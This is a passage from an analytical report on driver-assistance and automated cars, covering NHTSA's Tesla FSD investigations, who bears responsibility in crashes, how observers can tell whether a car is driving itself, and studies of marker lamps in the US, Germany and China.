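NHTSA has two further investigations into FSD. The older began in October 2024 and concerns sun glare, fog and other conditions that impair the cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the alleged defect as a failure to detect that the system is degraded and to warn the driver appropriately. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically precedes a recall. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the investigation covers about 3.2 million cars and that Tesla may be under-reporting related crashes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows that the agency was still asking Tesla for information in July.

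The other investigation covers about 2.88 million cars and was still open in June, according to Electrek. It concerns traffic violations such as running red lights and entering the wrong side of the road. By December 2025 NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash-order reports and four media reports that might be relevant. The agency asked Tesla to assess, for each alleged crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened adequately. This is a fairer test than whether the driver was legally responsible, because even an attentive driver may have too little time to stop a car that waits correctly at a red light and then suddenly drives off.

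### Who is responsible

Manufacturers reply that a Level 2 driver is responsible and has been told so. Ford tells BlueCruise users in its manual to keep their eyes on the road at all times, and Tesla states in its manual that the driver is responsible throughout. This argument is reasonable when the driver's conduct would have been dangerous in any car. The NTSB found, for example, that the Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, and possibly further impaired by cannabis, while driving about 27 mph over the limit through roadworks. Manufacturers also cannot stop every owner who is determined to defeat their checks.

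The counter-argument is that manufacturers must design for foreseeable misuse, the mistakes and abuses they can expect from ordinary customers. Instructions in a manual do little to keep drivers watching a system that almost always works. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role. Tesla accepted in its recall filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

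Warnings also cannot make up for missing information. Above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control in the two Fords was designed not to slow down for a vehicle that the sensors had never detected moving. Ford made this choice to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. Its manual warned in general terms that the system was not for avoiding crashes, but did not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking remained on, though Ford said it would not expect such a system to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to brake in those conditions. A driver at 75 mph therefore had no good way of knowing that their own braking or steering was the only reliable protection against hitting a stopped car.

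The foreseeable-misuse argument also leaves open how much checking is enough. A system that warned drivers at every glance away might annoy them into ignoring it or switching it off. Even attentive drivers may fail to respond, like the Volvo drivers who hit an obstacle while looking at it. But the faults in San Antonio and Philadelphia are specific and probably fixable. The NTSB recommended that Ford's monitoring add up repeated short glances and distinguish the road from a phone held in front of it.

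Both the driver and the manufacturer can be at fault in a crash. In both Ford crashes, the NTSB gave the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause and listed shortcomings of the car as contributing factors. In August 2025 a Miami jury assigned Tesla 33% of the blame for a fatal 2019 Autopilot crash, and the rest to the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone with a foot on the accelerator. Tesla said it would appeal. In the Tempe case, by contrast, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

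### Successful supervision leaves no crash file

Investigators don't hear about drivers who see a stopped lorry and brake in time, so crash files mostly contain cases where supervision failed. This makes the percentages in them easy to misread. NHTSA's finding that 82% of drivers braked late or not at all covers only drivers who crashed, and leaves out many who braked early and so avoided a crash.

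Suppose drivers using one system meet 10,000 stopped vehicles that the car fails to detect, and brake in time for all but 10. Drivers using another system fail to brake in time for 1,000 out of 10,000. Supervision fails a hundred times as often with the second system, but in the crash records for both, nearly all the drivers braked late or not at all.

To tell the two systems apart, a regulator needs to know how many hazards drivers met, or at least how far they drove with the system on. NHTSA's reporting order does not require manufacturers to provide that mileage. Comparing the crashes with similar ones in manual driving would also help, since drivers who hit a stopped lorry while driving manually often brake late too.

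The number of crash reports is not a reliable guide to a company's crash rate, because companies differ in how they find out about crashes. Most of the other manufacturers that NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers to report them, while Tesla's cars often sent the data automatically. A company that is better at detecting its own crashes will look worse in a count of reports. NHTSA therefore also looked at how each crash happened and whether an attentive driver could have avoided it, rather than basing its case against Autopilot on the number of reports alone.

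## What an observer can see from outside

A car's records can show afterwards which system was on, if they survive the crash and somebody can read them. A cyclist, a following driver or a police officer has to judge at the time, from what they can see. This is hard because the operating mode is a state of the car's software, so nothing on the outside has to change when a driver switches on partial automation. Stanton, Eriksson and colleagues point out in *Turing in the Driver's Seat* that a Tesla Model S looks like any other medium-sized saloon, and that a driver who recognises one still doesn't know whether Autopilot is on.

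Observers have to rely on indirect signs to tell whether a car is driving itself, and it is easy to confuse whether someone is in the driver's seat with whether that person is driving. People who are close enough can often see if the seat is occupied, but they may not be able to see whether the occupant is driving.

### Hands, eyes and empty seats

Most people would probably look for hands off the wheel. NPR's *Seniors embrace Tesla automated driving technology despite questions about safety* (2026) describes an 89-year-old woman who barely touches the wheel or pedals of her Tesla on the steep, winding road to her house near Denver. Tesla's system is Level 2, so she is still the driver, though someone who saw her hands in her lap might conclude otherwise.

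Hands on the wheel don't show that someone is driving manually, because hands-on systems require them too. In the month-long Tesla trial, drivers already had a hand on the wheel about half the times the car reminded them to hold it. An observer often can't see the hands anyway, because the door and dashboard hide the lower part of the wheel, where many people hold it when driving manually.

An observer also can't tell from the driver's gaze whether the car is driving itself. A driver properly supervising a hands-free system watches the road, as a manual driver does. A driver looking down at a phone may be driving manually and dangerously, failing to supervise a Level 2 system, or using a Level 3 system as intended.

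*Interaction between pedestrians and Wizard of Oz automated vehicles* (Rodríguez Palmeiro, 2017) describes an experiment in which the hands and gaze of the person behind the wheel were misleading. On a closed road, a fake driver sat behind the wheel, sometimes reading a newspaper, while the passenger beside them drove the car with a joystick. Most participants wrongly reported that the car was driving itself at least some of the time. The newspaper and the signs on the car made no significant difference to the gap participants needed before they would cross, although most said these features had influenced them.

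An empty driver's seat in a moving car is much stronger evidence that the car is driving itself, but someone may still be controlling it from elsewhere. An owner may be using a phone to move it out of a tight parking space, or an operator may be steering it from an office over the mobile network. It can also be hard for an observer to be sure that the seat is empty.

### Sensors, company names and staff

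Roof sensors show what equipment a car carries, but not whether the car is using it to drive. Waymo's robotaxis have a dome on the roof and the company's livery on the doors, even when an employee is driving manually. A car without a dome may still be steering itself, as many Teslas do. Jenness and colleagues chose a Cadillac because it could pass for an automated car, and a driver supervised it throughout.

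Staff in the car can also make it harder to tell from outside who is driving or supervising. Bloomberg's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025) mentions a video in which a test rider in a Tesla robotaxi said that an employee in the front seat had to intervene. If the employee sits on the passenger side, a passer-by sees an empty driver's seat and may not realise that anyone is supervising. With an employee behind the wheel, the car looks like any other, even when the software is doing all the driving.

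An observer on the street can't see remote staff, and the car looks the same whether they are driving it or only advising it. They are the drivers if they steer and brake, but if they only give advice, for instance on how to get round a blocked lane, the automated driving system is still driving.

### Is anyone in the driver's seat?

*Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (Berge, de Winter and colleagues, 2024) tested how well cyclists can answer this question. On a closed route at Delft University of Technology, 37 people repeatedly cycled past a Toyota Yaris, which approached the cycle path at about 10 km/h and stopped 1.5 m short of it. In half of the encounters, a car-seat costume hid the driver's head and upper body, and the driver held only the lower part of the wheel. In the other half, the driver sat in plain view with both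 hands on top of the wheel and looked straight at the cyclist.

The researchers said nothing about driverless cars before the first four rides. In interviews afterwards, 11 of the 37 cyclists (30%) mentioned that the driver had been missing. Another 19 talked about a driver without saying one was missing, and seven didn't mention a driver at all. A few may have noticed the empty seat and not thought it worth mentioning, but the interviewers asked whether anything had stood out.

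The researchers then explained that the car sometimes drove without a driver, and asked the cyclists to call out "Yes, driver" or "No driver" as early as they could on four more rides. The cyclists also had to read two letters from a sign on the other side of the path, so that they wouldn't stare at the car the whole way. The 34 cyclists with usable recordings were right in 127 of 136 encounters, or 93%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Six cyclists made the nine mistakes, which were missing a visible driver five times and reporting a driver who was not visible four times.

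Most cyclists could see whether someone was in the seat, but only when they were looking for it. On those rides, they spent 45% of the 10 seconds before they passed the car looking at it, compared with 27% on the earlier rides, and they slowed down slightly more. A cyclist in real traffic would also have other vehicles to watch, and a car travelling at 50 km/h would leave far less time to look inside.

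The experiment doesn't measure whether cyclists can tell if a car is driving itself, because a person drove the Yaris every time. A cyclist who saw the costume and called out "No driver" was wrong, but the researchers counted the answer as correct.

Results from other experiments are less encouraging. Berge and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Hensch and colleagues in which 79% of participants correctly reported that a car had no driver when none was visible. When a driver was visible, only 52% recognised this, presumably because of glare on the windscreen. Some of the 79% may therefore have reported no driver only because they couldn't see into the car.

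Suppose 100 people see a car with no visible driver and another 100 see one with a driver. In the first group, 79 correctly report an empty seat, and in the second, 48 fail to recognise the driver. If all 48 said the seat was empty, 79 of the 127 reports of an empty seat would be right, or 62%.

In a 2019 study by AlAdawy and colleagues, also summarised by Berge and colleagues, people looking at photographs often couldn't tell whether a car had a driver, particularly when the scene was dark or the windscreen reflected the light. Both conditions are common, so a pedestrian who looks for the driver quite often won't be able to tell whether there is one. In several earlier experiments, pedestrians noticed the missing driver in about 80 to 90% of encounters, but those cars carried conspicuous signals to make the automation believable.

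### Can people tell from the way a car moves?

When someone is in the driver's seat, the car's motion is one of the few clues to whether they are driving. Researchers have tested how useful this clue is by adapting the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by its answers alone. In the driving versions, the judge decides whether a person or software is controlling a car.

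Stanton and colleagues filmed a Tesla Model S from a following car on main roads and motorways between Coventry and Birmingham. They picked 60 five-second clips of lane changes. In half of them, the driver started the manoeuvre with the indicator and Autopilot steered, while in the other half the driver steered. In an online survey, 769 people saw a labelled example of each kind and then classified the clips.

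| Viewers' answer | Autopilot was steering | The driver was steering |
|---|---|---|
| "Autopilot" | 8,889 | 8,241 |
| "Human driver" | 8,804 | 8,391 |

Viewers correctly judged whether Autopilot was steering 17,280 times out of 34,325, or 50.3%, which is no better than guessing. They answered "Autopilot" almost equally often whether it was steering or not. But the clips were short and compressed, and showed only successful lane changes, filmed from behind. A driver who followed the same car for ten minutes might do better, because they would also see how it handled bends, slower traffic and changes of speed limit.

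Stange, Kühn and Vollrath, in *Human driver reaction to L3 vehicles in mixed traffic*, gave participants more cues. In a driving simulator, 51 drivers met other vehicles in four motorway situations and rated each vehicle's behaviour from 1 (automated) to 5 (human-driven). In one situation, the simulated Level 3 cars stayed at least 1.8 or 2 seconds behind the participant, while one of the simulated human drivers came within 1 second. The Level 3 cars were already doing 80 km/h when they reached a sign for an 80 km/h limit, while the simulated human drivers were still doing 85 or 90 km/h when they were 125 m past it.

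The drivers recognised the Level 3 cars by their behaviour, more clearly in some situations than in others. Stange and colleagues give average ratings, not a percentage that could be compared with the 50% in the Tesla survey. They also scripted the two kinds of car to behave differently. Their result shows that people associate caution and obeying the rules with automation, but it will hold on real roads only to the extent that real cars behave as the scripted ones did.

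Not all driving software keeps to the speed limit. Tesla's European software could exceed it by up to 50% until the company reduced the margin. *Behavioral Reactions and Adaptations of Manual Drivers in Mixed Traffic*, the German Research Foundation's (DFG) summary of a follow-up project, suggests that a small fraction of human drivers, such as novices, keep to the rules as strictly as the simulated Level 3 cars. Because manually driven cars still far outnumber Level 3 cars, even a small fraction of human drivers could account for most of the rule-abiding cars on the road.

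The best test of a real car under both human and software control took place on public roads in Guangzhou. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards human-compatible autonomous car*, had 69 passengers ride in the back of a Level 4 car made by WeRide, with a thick black curtain hiding the front seats. The 3.4 km route had three stages. Either a person or the software drove each stage, and passengers then said which had driven, answering "AI driver", "not sure" or "human driver". The law required an engineer in the front passenger seat throughout.

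Passengers identified the software more often than chance when it was driving, but their answers were close to chance when a person was driving. Evidently they could sometimes feel that the software was driving, but nothing they felt assured them that a person was. A third of the passengers worked for WeRide and may have been familiar with the way its cars drive. People on the pavement also have less to go on than passengers, who can feel how the car brakes over several minutes.

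The differences that let an observer tell software from a human driver may not last, because some developers are trying to make their cars drive more like people. In *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a driver in a simulator went straight at a junction while another car turned left, then judged whether a person or the new system had controlled the other car. The developers report that their system came quite close to human drivers in this test.

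### Classifying cars from their trajectories

Computers can measure a car's motion more precisely than people can. Maresca, Grazioli and colleagues (2024), in *Are you a robot?*, created 260 pairs of one-minute scenes in a traffic simulator. Baidu's Apollo software drove a car in one scene of each pair, and a licensed driver drove it with a gaming wheel in the other. A second car followed and filmed it. The best classifiers were right about 80% of the time from the video alone, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to about 93% with data on the car's speed, acceleration and position in the lane.

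The video result is closer to what a bystander or a roadside camera could achieve. But the classifiers only had to recognise one company's software, and people may drive differently with a gaming wheel than in a car they can feel moving.

In *SVBRD-LLM*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) filmed traffic at a junction in Austin, Texas, for more than 1,500 hours and extracted about 15 hours that included Waymo robotaxis. A language model compared how the Waymos and other vehicles moved and proposed rules for telling them apart, which the researchers then tested and refined.

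On average, the Waymos stayed 3.1 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, compared with 1.8 seconds for other vehicles, took 3.8 seconds to change lanes instead of 2.4, and braked hard 0.3 times per trip instead of 2.1. But no single rule was very reliable. The best one, that Waymos don't rush through yellow or red lights, was right 79% of the time, and the rule that they hold a steady position in the lane was right 61% of the time. All 20 rules together were right 90.0% of the time, slightly less than a conventional neural network at 91.5%.

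An accuracy of 90% is less impressive if most of the test vehicles were Waymos. The rules correctly labeled 98.0% of the Waymos, and the F1 score, which combines this figure with the share of "Waymo" labels that were correct, was 93.3%. These figures imply that 89% of the "Waymo" labels were correct. For overall accuracy to be 90.0%, about 71% of the test vehicles must then have been Waymos. In that case, calling every vehicle a Waymo would have been right 71% of the time, and the rules would have mistaken about three in ten of the other vehicles for Waymos. This estimate is uncertain because the scores for simplified versions of the method don't fit a 71% share.

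Li and colleagues also identified the Waymos by their roof domes and livery, so the classifier learned to tell one company's cars from everything else, not whether a car was driving itself. The researchers would have labelled a Waymo as autonomous even if an employee had been driving it manually, and a Tesla running FSD as human-driven. To train a classifier to recognise the driving mode, they would need the same cars in both modes, with logs showing which was in use.

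### How much hidden hands prove

A sign can be much more common when the automation is on and still be poor evidence that it is on. In an example with invented numbers, 100 of the 1,000 cars on a road have driver assistance engaged. An observer can't see the driver's hands in half of those 100 cars and in a tenth of the other 900. The hands are therefore out of sight in 140 cars, and only 50 of these, about 36%, have driver assistance engaged.

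| | Assistance on | Assistance off | All cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands out of sight | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| Hands visible | 50 | 810 | 860 |
| All cars | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 cars with no visible hands, 50 have assistance on. Seeing no hands therefore raises the chance that a car has assistance on from 10% to 36%. An observer who assumed that every car with no visible hands was steering itself would still be wrong nearly two times out of three, and would also miss half of the assisted cars.

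This is because hidden hands are five times as common with assistance on, but nine times as many cars have it off. If 300 of the 1,000 cars had assistance on, as might happen one day on a motorway, 68% of the cars with hidden hands would be using it. With only 20, the figure would be 9%. To be 90% sure when one car in ten has assistance on, an observer would need a sign 81 times as common with it on as with it off.

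The same arithmetic applies to classifiers. Suppose one is right 93% of the time about both automated and manually driven cars, and 10 in every 1,000 cars are automated. It will correctly flag about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 69 of the other 990, so only 12% of the cars it flags will be automated. This may be good enough for choosing which recordings a researcher should look at, but it is hardly good enough for issuing fines.

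### Videos of sleeping drivers

Descriptions of the 43 videos that NBC News collected in 2026 show how much people read into footage of drivers. Popa describes the videos as showing Tesla owners asleep or otherwise distracted, while *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), from Raja Krishnamoorthi's office, describes all 43 as appearing to show people asleep. The difference affects whether all 43 can be used as evidence of drivers sleeping.

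A video of a driver looking at a phone is almost no evidence of whether the car is driving itself, because people do this in manually driven cars every day. A driver who is really asleep at motorway speed is much stronger evidence that it is. A car travelling at 30 m/s and pointing 1 degree away from the direction of its lane moves sideways at about 0.5 m/s, so with 0.85 m to spare on each side, it would cross the line in less than 2 seconds. If the car stays in its lane for half a minute while the driver sleeps, something else is almost certainly steering.

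Even a video may not show which system is on, and it is often unclear whether the driver is asleep. Fox 5 NY's *Is this Cybertruck driver asleep at the wheel?* (2026) reports on a 27-second clip of a man with his head tilted back who makes no noticeable movement. He might have been asleep, ill or joking. Dark glasses hide the eyes from the observer and sometimes from the car's own camera. According to Popa, owners have also defeated that camera with doll heads and photographs of themselves.

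Lambert (2026), in *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD*, describes owners who post videos of themselves sleeping, playing games and watching television as the car drives. A video from inside may include the car's screen, which shows whether the system is on, but one filmed through the window of a passing car usually won't. However, owners who film themselves have a reason to exaggerate, and may pretend to be asleep to get attention. One owner did tell NBC that he sleeps with the system running, and that "the taboo has fallen away" as the system has improved.

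Police in California can act against a driver who is asleep without knowing whether the car is driving itself. KABC's *Tesla driver caught on video sleeping behind the wheel* (2026) notes that sleeping behind the wheel is illegal there whether or not the car is autonomous. The Korean news report *테슬라 자율주행 믿고 '꿀잠' 잔 美 운전자에 벌금* (서, 2026), citing the New York Post, says that highway patrol officers near Solano County noticed a driver in dark sunglasses slumped forward in a Tesla going 60 mph. They stopped the car, and the driver was fined.

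A bystander's video is less likely to lead to a penalty. In the case KABC covered, a witness on a freeway in Colton filmed a woman who seemed to be asleep and called the police at once, but the officers couldn't find her car. Guessing Headlights' *An Uber Passenger Filmed His Driver Apparently Asleep at the Wheel* describes a passenger who filmed his driver in March 2026 and took the video to the Orange County Sheriff's Department. He said the department declined it because deputies had to see the driver asleep themselves. Uber wouldn't tell him whether it had taken any action.

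These are individual cases from one state, so they don't establish a general police policy. But they suggest that the 13 Californian citations NBC found are a poor measure of how many people sleep at the wheel, since a driver may escape a penalty unless an officer is nearby.

In his September letter to the transport secretary, Krishnamoorthi asked for an assessment of the cabin camera. He also asked whether NHTSA had discussed the videos with Tesla, what Tesla had told the agency about how often drivers sleep or use laptops, and what findings would lead NHTSA to treat the monitoring as a safety defect. He requested a written answer by 30 September. Tesla, the transport department and NHTSA did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

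Krishnamoorthi also asked how many crashes and other incidents involving inattentive, drowsy or disengaged drivers the agency had identified since January 2024. A reliable count would be more informative than any number of videos.

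## Labels and lamps that show a car is driving itself

People outside a car can rarely tell whether it is driving itself, but a label or lamp could show them. The effect on road safety would depend on how they respond. A following driver might leave more room, a passing driver might stare, and someone in a hurry might cut in because they expect the car to brake.

### A marked car on Maryland's motorways

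Jenness and colleagues tested these responses in 2019 on 48 trips around a fixed motorway route in Maryland. The US regulator published their results in June 2026. Their Cadillac looked ordinary on 16 trips. On the other 32, it had an equipment pod on the roof and the words "self-driving" and "automated vehicle" on its sides and rear. An illuminated sign at the back of the pod read "Automation ON" on half of these 32 trips and "Automation OFF" on the other half.

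The researchers also varied the driving style. On half the trips of each kind, the car's Level 2 system, Super Cruise, kept strictly to the speed limit while the driver's hands stayed out of sight below the wheel. On the rest, the driver steered with hands high on the wheel and let the speed vary, up to 5 mph over the limit. As a result, the sign read "Automation ON" on eight trips when the driver was steering.

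A researcher in the Cadillac's back seat, behind tinted glass, noted how 3,758 drivers reacted as they passed in the next lane. A glance counted as long if it lasted more than 2 seconds. Cameras timed the passing cars, and sensors measured the gaps in front of and behind the Cadillac. The researchers defined tailgating as staying less than 1 second behind for at least 20 seconds, and cutting in as entering the lane ahead with a gap of less than 0.6 seconds, or about 16 m at 60 mph.

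The percentages in the table come from the published counts and combine the two driving styles.

| | Unmarked | "Automation OFF" | "Automation ON" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing drivers who gave the car a long glance | 2.9% | 28.4% | 30.8% |
| Passing drivers who looked surprised | 0.1% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| Average passing time, manual style | 4.6 s | 5.7 s | 6.0 s |
| Average passing time, automated style | 4.4 s | 5.8 s | 5.5 s |
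| Drivers who moved a lane further away while passing | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| Following vehicles that tailgated | 11.1% | 14.1% | 10.2% |
| Vehicles entering the lane ahead that cut in | 11.8% | 12.7% | 14.3% |

The markings drew attention. Three in ten passing drivers looked at the marked car for more than 2 seconds, long enough for a car at 60 mph to travel 54 m. Twenty drivers waved or gestured at it, and people in 28 vehicles seemed to be photographing it, some of them apparently while driving. Nobody gestured at the unmarked car or seemed to photograph it. Drivers also took about a second longer to pass the marked car and were more likely to move a lane further away from it, but they did not tailgate it or cut in front of it significantly more often.

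The driving style made much less difference. When the car was unmarked, 18 of 588 passing drivers gave it a long glance if its driver's hands were hidden, and 17 of 612 did if the hands were visible. Without a label, hardly anyone seems to have noticed that the car was steering itself. Passing drivers took slightly longer to overtake the Cadillac when it was driven in the manual style, probably because it was sometimes going faster. They moved into and out of the lane beside it more often when it was driven in the automated style.

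### What the ON and OFF signs add

The car had a pod on its roof and writing down its sides, so people might have stared at it whatever its sign said. It looked almost identical with either sign lit, so comparing the two helps separate the effect of the message from that of the car's unusual appearance. When the sign read "ON", significantly more drivers looked surprised and significantly fewer tailgated. Jenness and colleagues conclude that drivers were responding partly to what the sign meant.

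Both differences are weaker evidence than they seem, because the observer who judged whether drivers looked surprised knew which sign was lit. The researchers had planned to show video of the drivers to judges who didn't know, but the footage was too poor.

The tailgating figures come from radar, so the observer could not have influenced them. But this was one of eight comparisons between the signs, and a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 44 tests. If the signs had no effect at all and the eight tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold would be

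1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%.

Only the difference in surprise is large enough to remain after a correction for this; the difference in tailgating is not. Each sign was also lit on only 16 trips, so unusually dense traffic on a few of them could have affected the result. The unmarked car's tailgating rate fell between the rates for "ON" and "OFF", so even if the difference is real, it is unclear whether "ON" made drivers keep back or "OFF" made them come closer.

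The comparison between the signs is more relevant to lamps than the comparison between the marked and unmarked cars. A lamp changes one small detail on a car that otherwise looks normal, so it would probably attract far fewer stares than the mocked-up Cadillac did. Most of the Maryland drivers had probably never encountered an automated car, and the staring should fade as such cars become familiar. The experiment can't show whether some drivers would then start to take advantage of automated cars.

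### Marked cars in two simulators

German driving schools usually mark their cars, which warns other drivers to expect cautious driving. Fuest, Feierle and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of marking automated vehicles on human drivers on highways*, asked whether marking automated cars would help in the same way. In a simulator in Munich, 40 people met an automated car at roadworks, in a traffic jam and during a lane change, once with a marking and once without. The car always kept strictly to German motorway rules.

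The marking did not affect how appropriate or disturbing participants found the car's driving, or measures of their own driving such as the gap they left and when they changed lanes. Fuest and colleagues suggest that participants may already have been able to tell from the car's behaviour that it was automated, in which case a marking would add little. They also note that participants were meeting such behaviour for the first time and might adapt after repeated encounters.

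The British GATEway project tested more directly whether drivers take advantage of automated cars. *Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017), from the transport research company TRL, describes a simulator study of 60 drivers. The drivers first read that automated cars avoid risks and obey traffic laws. They could recognise these cars by a sensor, either raised on a roof rack or mounted directly on the roof, where it was less obvious. The simulator made automated and human-driven cars behave identically, so any difference in how the drivers responded to them could come only from the drivers' beliefs.

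In one task, drivers had to cross a stream of 20 cars travelling at 20 mph, with gaps that grew from 0.5 to 6.5 seconds. They accepted an average gap of 4.42 seconds when 80% of the cars were automated and 4.62 seconds when 20% were. The difference is only just statistically significant and equals less than 2 m of road. Drivers did not seek out gaps in front of automated cars, which were behind the chosen gap in 18% of crossings when they made up 20% of the traffic and in 82% when they made up 80%. Drivers also did not accept smaller gaps in front of automated cars than in front of others.

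In the other task, drivers were stuck behind a slow car on a dual carriageway and could pull out in front of a car approaching in the overtaking lane. Most waited for the approaching car to pass.

| Approaching car | Drives in which the driver pulled out in front |
|---|---|
| Human-driven | 9 of 120 |
| Automated, less obvious sensor | 15 of 120 |
| Automated, obvious sensor | 21 of 120 |

TRL considered the numbers too small to test, although the pattern is what one would expect if drivers exploited automated cars they could recognise. Four people accounted for nearly half of the 45 cases, and only one of them said that the type of car had influenced him. He thought automated cars dropped back when he pulled out, but the human-driven ones did exactly the same.

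Some participants' comments afterwards are more worrying than their behaviour in the simulator. One woman said she had been "actively looking for self-driving vehicles" at the junction because she felt she could use a smaller gap. A few others said they would pull out in front of an automated car if they were in a hurry. Nobody in the simulator was in a hurry, and the participants described themselves as unusually patient and careful drivers, so the study may understate how readily a late and impatient driver would pull out.

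### The turquoise lamp

The leading proposal for marking cars is the ADS marker lamp, an exterior lamp that lights only while an automated driving system (ADS) is driving. Unlike a label on the bodywork, it can change with the operating mode. The usual specification is SAE International's *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025), known as J3134. SAE first issued it in May 2019 and revised it in December 2025. It covers how the lamps should perform, where they should go and when they should switch on and off. It is a recommended practice, so it binds a carmaker only where a regulator or a permit requires it.

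The lamp is turquoise mainly because other lights on the road already use the more obvious colours. Mercedes-Benz argues in *Automated driving in Germany* (2025) that people recognise turquoise quickly and can easily tell it from other vehicle lamps, traffic lights and emergency lights. It also cites studies in which turquoise did better than other colours on physiological and psychological measures.

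Mercedes puts the lamps in the headlights, tail lights and door mirrors. They glow steadily while Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, is on. Nevada and California allowed the company to test them from the end of 2023. In March 2025, the Stuttgart regional council granted a permit that covers all of Germany and runs until July 2028.

These permits are all for testing, so they do not let Mercedes sell the lamps to ordinary customers. The California Highway Patrol's *Mercedes-Benz Blue-Green Marker Lamps* (2024) sets out California's conditions. Mercedes must own the cars, and one of its employees must be in the driver's seat at all times. The lamps must comply with J3134 and may light only while Drive Pilot is engaged, except in stationary tests and demonstrations. If the permit lapses, Mercedes may leave the lamps on the cars but must disable them. The bulletin also reminds officers that while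 Drive Pilot is engaged, the law does not treat the person in the seat as a driver, so several driving rules do not apply to them.

The stated purpose of the California permit is to study how other road users respond. Mercedes has since run field tests in the United States and Germany, and *ADS Marker Lamps*, a paper on the results, reports that lighting the lamps did not impede traffic or cause unnecessary risk. The company's customer studies found strong interest in the lamps. Mercedes did all this research itself and wants regulators to approve the lamps, so an independent test would be more convincing. Finding that the lamps do no harm also doesn't show that they help anyone. Mercedes has less use for the lamps now that it has dropped Drive Pilot from its revised S-Class.

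### China's blue lamps

In China, the public could buy cars with similar lamps, but these cars could not drive themselves. The lamps showed that driver assistance was on. Li Auto introduced them in 2022, and other carmakers followed, usually fitting them to the door mirrors or low on the bumpers. According to Gasgoo's *External Driver-Assistance Indicator Lights Banned for Failing to Meet China's National Standards* (2026), the vast majority of cars with the lamps had only advanced Level 2 systems.

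On 29 July 2026, a motoring blogger leaked a notice that barred the lamps on newly approved models from 27 July. News outlets disagreed about how official the notice was. Caixin's *China Bans Assisted Driving Indicator Lights Amid Safety Concerns* (2026) reported the ban as fact, while TechNode's *China reportedly moves to bar blue ADAS lights on newly certified vehicle* (2026) was more cautious. Sixth Tone's *Out of the Blue* (2026) attributed the notice to the industry ministry, but added that a state-affiliated standards institute had criticised the lamps without directly confirming the ban. According to Internet Info Agency's *"Smart Driving Blue Light" to Be Phased Out of New Models* (2026), no authority had explicitly banned the lamps, but several carmakers had said they would drop them from new models.

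These accounts are easier to reconcile if the ministry told the bodies that approve cars to enforce an old rule rather than making a new one. The existing lighting standard, GB 4785, allows only white, red and amber or yellow lamps on the outside of ordinary cars. Gasgoo explains that a 2021 draft of a related standard would have reserved blue lamps for Level 3 and above, but the final 2024 version left this out. In November the newspaper China Quality News (2026) wrote that regulators had halted the lamps in July under the existing standard.

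The standards institute objected mainly that the lamps can dazzle and distract other people at night, and that other drivers are more likely to cut in on cars with the lamps or follow them closely. Many carmakers had also built the lamps into the turn signals, which could then glow blue. China Quality News adds that a lit lamp may encourage the car's own driver to relax.

On 20 October the ministry published a draft standard that would let carmakers fit blue-green lamps to cars with Level 3 systems or above, but not to other cars, according to Gasgoo's *Official Stance* (2026). The lamps would have to light automatically whenever the automated driving system was on and stay off at Level 2 or below, and the driver could not switch them by hand. Comments are open until 19 December 2026, and the ministry plans to apply the standard from 1 January 2028.

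The draft follows a principle that Wang Yu, an official at an industry association, had put forward in August. Wang told National Business Daily (2026) that the lamp should show who is responsible, not advertise a feature. On that principle, a Level 2 car doesn't need the lamp, since the driver remains responsible.

### Do drivers cut in on marked cars?

The claim that drivers cut in on cars showing a blue lamp is plausible. Zeng Qinglin, general manager of the Chinese car brand Yijing, wrote that they do this deliberately because they expect the car to brake, and that the sudden braking startles the person inside. China Quality News reports a joke among owners that anyone may push in once the blue lamp is on. It says Level 2 systems tend to keep a long gap and give way when another car moves in close, and that some drivers cut in on these cars or tail them to test their limits.

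Neither Sixth Tone nor China Quality News gives counts of cars cutting in. At 30 m/s, a car that stays 2 seconds behind the vehicle ahead leaves a gap of 60 m, compared with 30 m at 1 second. Drivers will move into the longer gap more often whether or not the car has a lamp. A longer gap, rather than the lamp, may therefore be why owners noticed more cars cutting in after they switched the system on.

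The Maryland experiment makes it possible to separate the effect of the marking from that of the automation, because Super Cruise drove the Cadillac both marked and unmarked. When the car was unmarked, 31 of the 222 vehicles that entered the lane ahead of it cut in (14.0%), compared with 33 of 212 when the sign read "Automation ON" (15.6%). The number of vehicles that entered the lane was also similar.

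But the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Across all trips, 13.5% of the vehicles that entered the lane ahead of the marked car cut in, compared with 11.8% for the unmarked one. A rough 95% interval for the effect of marking runs from a decrease of 2 percentage points to an increase of 5. At the upper end, marking would raise the rate of cutting in by nearly half. The true uncertainty is larger because vehicles met on the same trip share the same traffic.

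The circumstances also differed. The Maryland drivers were mostly seeing a "self-driving" car for the first time, and outside the rush hour, whereas Chinese drivers had had four years to learn how cars with blue lamps behave. Some of the GATEway participants' remarks suggest that people would exploit automated cars once they trusted them to brake, and the drivers described in the Chinese reports may have reached that point. The experiments show only that marking a car did not make drivers who were new to such cars cut in much more often, so they don't refute the Chinese claim.

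A carmaker could settle the question fairly cheaply by lighting the lamp on a random half of the trips that use driver assistance and using the car's own sensors to count how often other vehicles moved in close. The July restriction would now make this harder with new Chinese models.

### The UN's draft rules

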